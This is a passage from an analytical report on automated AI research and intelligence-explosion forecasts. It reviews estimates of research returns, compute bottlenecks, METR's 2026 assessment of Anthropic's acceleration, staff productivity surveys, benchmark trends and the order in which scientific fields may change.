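| 0.4 | 1.52 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.3 | Unlimited, after 23 months |

Efficiency rises about 10-fold in the first year if r is 0.8 and about 38-fold if r is 1.2. Both increases would be dramatic, so in the short run the initial boost from automation may matter as much as whether r is above or below 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The model might fit well for a while and then fail as AI approaches some limit.

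Even for a given r, the speed of the explosion depends on β. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Jones's model rules this out. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. An infinite series of doublings would then take about 15 times as long as the first doubling, or nearly four years if the first takes three months.

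### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from periods when people did nearly all the work. If efficiency grew steadily in such a period, growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using the number of human researchers in a field to measure effort. They concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to far more advanced ones within months, without additional chips.

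Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets his own estimate beside this one and others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
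| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also depend on what researchers count. Tadepalli puts growth in efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in staff at leading AI companies at about 2.4-fold, which gives his r of 1.07. His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from an improvement of about 10% a year to a 3.2-fold improvement.

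Staff numbers also leave out the computing power companies use for experiments, which has grown faster than their workforces. If that computing power counts as research effort, the same efficiency figure gives an r of only 0.8.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model in the *Takeoff speeds report* starts earlier, when AI does only part of the work. It is "compute-centric" because it measures the distance to full automation as an increase in computing power, adjusted for better software. Davidson then estimates how quickly investment and increasingly automated research would cover that distance. From this, he estimates that AI would take about three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

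As an invented example, suppose covering this distance requires 10,000 times as much adjusted computing power. If that power grew tenfold every year, this would take four years. If AI's contribution to research raised the growth to 20-fold in the second year and 50-fold in the third, it would take three years.

The model also includes an opposing effect, in which people move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over others, so replacing everyone there requires more copies of the AI. Davidson trusts the model more on capabilities than on economic growth, because its growth figures leave out various delays in putting AI to use.

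### Chips and money

AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each of these feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at:

- about 50% for better software;
- about 65% for better chip technology;
- about 80% for producing more chips.

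The chip production loop is the most likely to work, but it is probably also the slowest, because building a chip factory can take years. It would also involve construction and investment that outsiders could see. A sudden jump with little visible warning therefore depends mainly on the software loop, which is the least certain of the three.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. This requires fully automating software research but only 5% automation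 in other sectors. A software feedback loop too weak to produce explosive growth by itself could therefore still contribute to it.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks. This surprisingly low figure is based on the assumption that slow progress on the tasks left to people can't hold back everything else, but Jones and Tonetti think it will. The article accepts that such bottlenecks matter but argues that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

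### More researchers or better ones

The basic model also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks and can't do more work in total.

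Tadepalli estimates capability growth from AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In his data, the time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for automated research to keep speeding itself up.

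To allow for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the combinations. If he is right, an explosion depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run at a given level of performance.

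The capability estimate is uncertain because it treats longer tasks as harder, although choosing a research direction can take an hour and still require rare judgement. The estimate of how work divides between long and short tasks is also uncertain, because it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency, so its results could be off in either direction.

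### How much a better model must help

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how useful each new model must be to AI researchers for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Their condition is roughly:

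r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, so each extra point must increase research effort by at least 15% for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point is probably rising.

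Their conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The calculation therefore can't show whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who helped write the paper, say in a note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss several reasons why one might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

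### Do experiments need more chips?

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two methods produced opposite results. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour can largely replace computing power. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about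 zero, so extra labour would be useless without more chips.

To see how much this matters, suppose labour and computing power are equally important at first. Research labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 0.61, Tadepalli's central assumption | 2.7 times |
| 0 | None |

A shortage of computing power can also raise the value of r needed for an explosion. Suppose research effort depends one third on labour and two thirds on computing power for experiments, roughly the spending shares that Ho and Whitfill use. If labour doubles while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises by only about 26%. For progress to accelerate, r would then have to exceed 3, and only the upper ends of some estimates are that high.

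The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. If this applied to every experiment, r would again only need to exceed 1. The reply fails if companies have to test ideas at the full scale of their newest systems. The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results don't settle it.

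Some improvements also become valuable only when developers train larger models. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6, so progress with a fixed stock of chips could be much slower than past trends suggest. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Researchers may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger systems, and might have looked for different improvements if they had no prospect of more chips.

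### Ideas get harder to find

In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. The growth model includes this effect through β, and an r above 1 means that the number of AI researchers grows more than enough to offset it.

A stronger objection is that β might not stay constant. Some improvements work only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Others can go only a little further. For example, a program already running at half its maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast. As AI uses up the easy gains, r could fall from above 1 to below 1.

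Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary "growth spurts" are likely. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new type of model. The slower parts of the research would then limit overall progress. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at the broader work that matters to the economy. A spurt could still be very disruptive. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

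### Can a million researchers work at once?

The growth model assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many worked on it, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

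Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools raise the ceiling, for example by letting engineers test changes to a factory in simulation. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. An r above 1 is then necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

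AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can share everything their predecessors learned without years of training. But copies may also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects future AI teams to be more diverse, and he still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. He mainly objects to confident forecasts of when it will happen.

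### Training runs take time

An AI system can't use an improvement to its training until someone has trained a new model with it. In the growth model, though, every gain takes effect immediately. Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that efficiency can't become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

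Suppose efficiency starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current level. Over five rounds it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If the same improvement happened continuously, efficiency would become infinite by the end of the first round. With separate rounds it stays finite, but if each round took three months, it would rise more than three-millionfold in 15 months.

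Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could shorten its own training. Ord doubts this could continue indefinitely. Some improvements, such as changes to the software that surrounds a model, may take only seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Redesigning the machines that make chips could take decades.

A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but might not prevent a fast takeoff. If each generation took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year. If training a useful successor always took a year, a jump within months would have to come from changes that don't need a full training run. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

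### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful missing figure is how fast leading AI models become more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

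AI companies could supply much of this information without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, because outside estimates are uncertain. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers. The breakdown would improve estimates of how fast research effort is growing, which is the other half of the calculation.

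Better figures on past progress still wouldn't show whether AI labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. Using AI agents instead of people would make the test cheaper. A cheaper but weaker method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

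Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period to see when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. *Notes* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, include a study of human and AI contributions to a public NanoGPT speed contest. Such a record is useful, but an experiment that varied the number of agents and the number of chips separately would be better, because it could measure both how much extra researchers help and how much computing power they need. Researchers would have to repeat it with much larger models to find out whether the results hold at the scale of the leading systems.

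## Measured speed of AI progress inside and outside the laboratories

The most detailed evidence on whether AI research is speeding up comes from a single company. On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Public data show a clear acceleration in 2024 and much weaker signs of another since.

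### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

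The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusion that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view. They had not expected a substantial acceleration when they began.

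### Turning test scores into a speed-up

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The calculation fits one line to the scores of models up to October 2025 and another to the scores of later models, then compares how steeply they rise:

speed-up = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

If a company's scores rose by 8 points a year before the break and by 15.2 points in the year after it, its speed-up is 1.9. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

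Different choices of data and method give different answers:

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of test tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Allowing for a one-off jump from a larger training run | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the assumption about task difficulty, which can change the result even when every score is exact.

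Suppose models released a year apart solve 50%, 70% and 90% of the tasks in a test. If the tasks are evenly spaced from easy to hard, ability rose by the same amount each year. If difficulty follows a bell curve, with few very hard tasks, ability rose about 1.4 times as much in the second year. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well.

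#### The baseline

A slow period before the break makes the later speed-up look larger. In the invented example, if the earlier rate had been 11 points a year rather than 8, the same later progress would be a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up with its rivals. This matters for takeoff because a company that is catching up should slow down again once it has caught up. Rodriguez also reports that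 Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

#### A jump or a new trend

Ord objects that Mythos, an Anthropic model, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Larger runs usually bring a one-off increase in ability, which can look like faster progress on a fitted line. In the invented example, if 4 of the 15.2 points came from such an increase, the remaining 11.2 points would give a speed-up of 1.4, the same figure Ord gets from the real scores.

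The best evidence against a one-off jump comes from the models that followed Mythos. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Brinsa reports that these models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible. METR's estimate is also higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes data from unreleased models. But three models are a small sample, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

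Comparing released and unreleased models also requires consistent dates. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. If a trend used public launch dates for released models and internal launch dates for unreleased ones, the newest models would appear too early on the graph, and recent progress would look too fast.

#### Tasks that are easy to check

The index mostly covers tasks with a clear right answer, such as passing a set of software tests, so it may exaggerate how much faster useful abilities are improving.

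Test scores could miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. We therefore can't tell from scores alone whether broader abilities are improving at twice the old rate.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same share implies that AI adds about a quarter to the old rate.

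METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power has kept growing, but its growth hasn't sped up enough to explain the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

Some of the remaining evidence comes from interviews. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try many more with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

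The timing of the acceleration gives little support to the 80% figure for October 2026. Rodriguez points out that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration, and that AI became the main cause later.

METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would stop further progress in the next twelve months. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main obstacles that could prevent automated research from continuing to speed itself up. However, METR's view of these possible shortages changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

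A doubling is well short of the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder. It also fits either a slow or a fast takeoff, because two fitted lines can't show whether the pace will change again.

### Evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Zvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic removed, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

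Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the decision makes METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

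How much weight Ord's objection deserves depends partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part it was free to publish. METR said the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason for others to do so too, if they trust METR's judgement. The published scores alone fit a speed-up of 1.4 times nearly as well as one of 2 times, and they don't show how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

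METR also disclosed some possible pressures on its judgement. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

### Anthropic's threshold

In its safety policy, Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double in its public risk report of August 2026.

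A private version of the same document was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Such estimates are too uncertain for 1.97 to be evidence that Anthropic was below its threshold.

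In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report. According to Rodriguez, the company has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this claim partly on the current pace and partly on what it expects from its next models. The filing therefore replaces the August statement as Anthropic's position, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

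### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement:

| Level | Role of AI | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
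|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | At least does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 | Does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use by itself | None |

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges risks in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Companies don't yet measure automation in a standard way, so nobody can use the index to compare them.

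The index rose quickly to 26%, but it doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, work overall would be about 1.35 times as fast under the weak-link formula. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work. It could be smaller if the supervised tasks still take a long time, or if Claude mainly leads work that was never slowing progress.

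### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

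Even an accurate answer would not measure the company's progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run. In the weak-link formula, a twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work doubles the overall pace. The staff's answers are therefore arithmetically compatible with METR's estimate, but the 55% figure was chosen to make the two agree.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports the results of METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial can't show how much current models help, but it is still a good reason to distrust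 people's impressions of their own speed.

Self-reported gains from AI also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant estimated that AI tools had increased the speed of their work by a factor of 3, but its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People may use some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. A company could truthfully report either figure as a productivity gain.

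Anthropic had relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the fourfold productivity gain that staff later reported would mean if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

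Records of finished work don't rely on people's impressions, but they are also hard to interpret. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He found that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research.

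This assumes that each line is as useful as before and that AI doesn't write longer programs to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. His figure is also for individual researchers, whose output can double without doubling the company's rate of progress.

### The public record

The public capabilities index shows an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

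METR's comparison for Anthropic therefore starts at about the time the whole field was speeding up. If Anthropic had sped up with the rest of the field, a further doubling would be on top of that earlier acceleration. But if it was slow to benefit from reasoning models, part of its recent speed-up may be the same improvement, delayed.

Epoch AI's scores also show that a badly chosen baseline can be misleading. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) scores 127.6, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154.0 in a slightly different edition of the data. Straight lines between these three models give growth of 1.3 points a year before April 2024 and 16.4 points a year afterwards, an apparent twelvefold acceleration.

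The main reason is that GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus beat its score by only 0.3 points, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 looks almost flat at first. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by about 4 or 5 points either way. Epoch AI's estimate is more reliable because it compares longer periods and doesn't depend on one early model.

A stricter test is whether an accelerating curve predicts new results better than a steady one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fit, since a flexible curve can match past data closely but predict badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The test dates from April 2026, so it is good evidence for the earlier acceleration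 but can't confirm what METR found at Anthropic in October.

Time horizons can no longer show whether AI progress is speeding up, because METR's tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a horizon of 12 hours was already close to the longest that METR could measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. Such tasks are increasingly expensive to create and check, since a skilled person may need days to complete one. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not whether horizons are doubling faster than before.

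Other public tests show only a modest lead for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with other companies' models and with the trend in earlier results. Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. Its largest lead was about three months, on the software test SWE-bench Pro, though it may have memorised some of the answers. On computer security tests, it was essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

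If Anthropic had been level with its rivals in October 2025 and then progressed twice as fast as they did, it would have been about six months ahead by April 2026. Its actual lead was smaller, which suggests that Anthropic started from behind, that other companies sped up too, or that most of its acceleration came after Mythos Preview. These explanations would have different consequences for the rest of the industry, and we can't tell which is right from the scores of one company's unreleased models.

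Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models also give a rough measure of how far internal AI is ahead of public AI. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and still hadn't released it when METR published its report in November. A gap of about four months is within the usual range, so it isn't yet evidence for a fast takeoff over a slow one.

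## The order in which fields are expected to change

AI's largest recent gains have been in software and mathematics. People who expect other fields to follow often describe a rough order in which software and other commercial work change first, then mathematics, then biology, then the rest of science. No single author seems to argue for the whole sequence, which combines separate claims about where AI companies focus their effort, which answers a computer can check, and how long experiments take.

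### From software to the laboratory

Software comes first partly because AI companies have chosen it. Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and works on other abilities mainly to raise or earn money. Software also has paying customers, and models can learn from a vast stock of public code. Cao Yuan, a former Google DeepMind researcher, similarly says in an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026) that the large AI companies still rank programming, commercial products and bigger models above science. Coding also had to improve before AI could do much science, because an automated researcher has to write its own programs and carry out long sequences of steps.

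Other commercial work fits this stage less well. Businesses would pay a great deal for AI that could do most office jobs, but Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in November 2026 that he saw little progress in most jobs outside mathematics and coding.

There is little commercial demand for mathematics, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AI's ability in mathematics may even have overtaken its ability in software. Patel told Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. Whether software or mathematics comes first therefore depends on whether one considers how widely people use AI or how it compares with the best humans.

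Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that desk-based research will flourish by 2030, with more software, more mathematical results and more early-stage molecular biology. It expects software and mathematics to benefit most because experiments hold them back less. Biology has rich data but slow experiments, and the effect will vary within the field. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks which tasks AI like today's might speed up by a factor of 10 or 100, and suggests that designing new kinds of experiment and understanding concepts would speed up only a little.

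The remaining sciences are expected to change last because many of them need costly equipment and allow few repeated trials. Cao calls the cost and slowness of physical experiments the main obstacle to AI in science. Automated laboratories could run experiments faster, though robots are still slow and imprecise. Better predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. Cao expects AI to produce useful intermediate results, such as targets for new drugs, long before it makes a Nobel-level discovery by itself, which he thinks is at least 20 or 30 years away.

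Physics that consists of well-defined calculation is following mathematics closely, but physics that depends on new observations may change later. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics about 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test built from unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take a leading physicist about a day. In preliminary results in September, leading models solved about 60% of them. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. But researchers cannot check AI's proposals about quantum gravity, either by machine or by experiment.

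### Why checkable fields come first

Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when scoring each attempt is quick, cheap and hard to fool.

If a software test takes ten seconds, one computer can run more than 8,000 a day. If an animal experiment takes six months, a laboratory can run only two in succession each year. A thousand laboratories could run 2,000 a year, but an AI would still get only two chances a year to learn from one set of results before planning the next.

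*The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a column in News India Times, argues that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Feedback is slower in cancer research because living systems can take years to respond. The column concludes that AI's power is unlikely to keep climbing, since intelligence is worth less on the problems that remain.

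A field can also change early if it offers AI plenty of examples to imitate, even if its results are hard to check. No program can reliably score an essay, yet Hanson thinks AI writes essays well because language models learn from a huge amount of human writing. Practising on problems with checkable answers probably matters more for surpassing the best humans, because examples mostly show what people can already do.

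An earlier forecast based on checkability also failed. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* quotes Frey and Osborne's influential 2013 paper, which estimated how easily computers could take over different jobs. The paper predicted that computers would do relatively well where people could measure success and readily evaluate it. It assumed that a programmer had to write rules for every situation, but deep learning removed that requirement by letting systems learn from data. Epoch AI warns against assuming that the next tasks AI masters will resemble the ones it can do now. A training method that needed less feedback could change the order of fields again.

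### AI research first, or ordinary work first?

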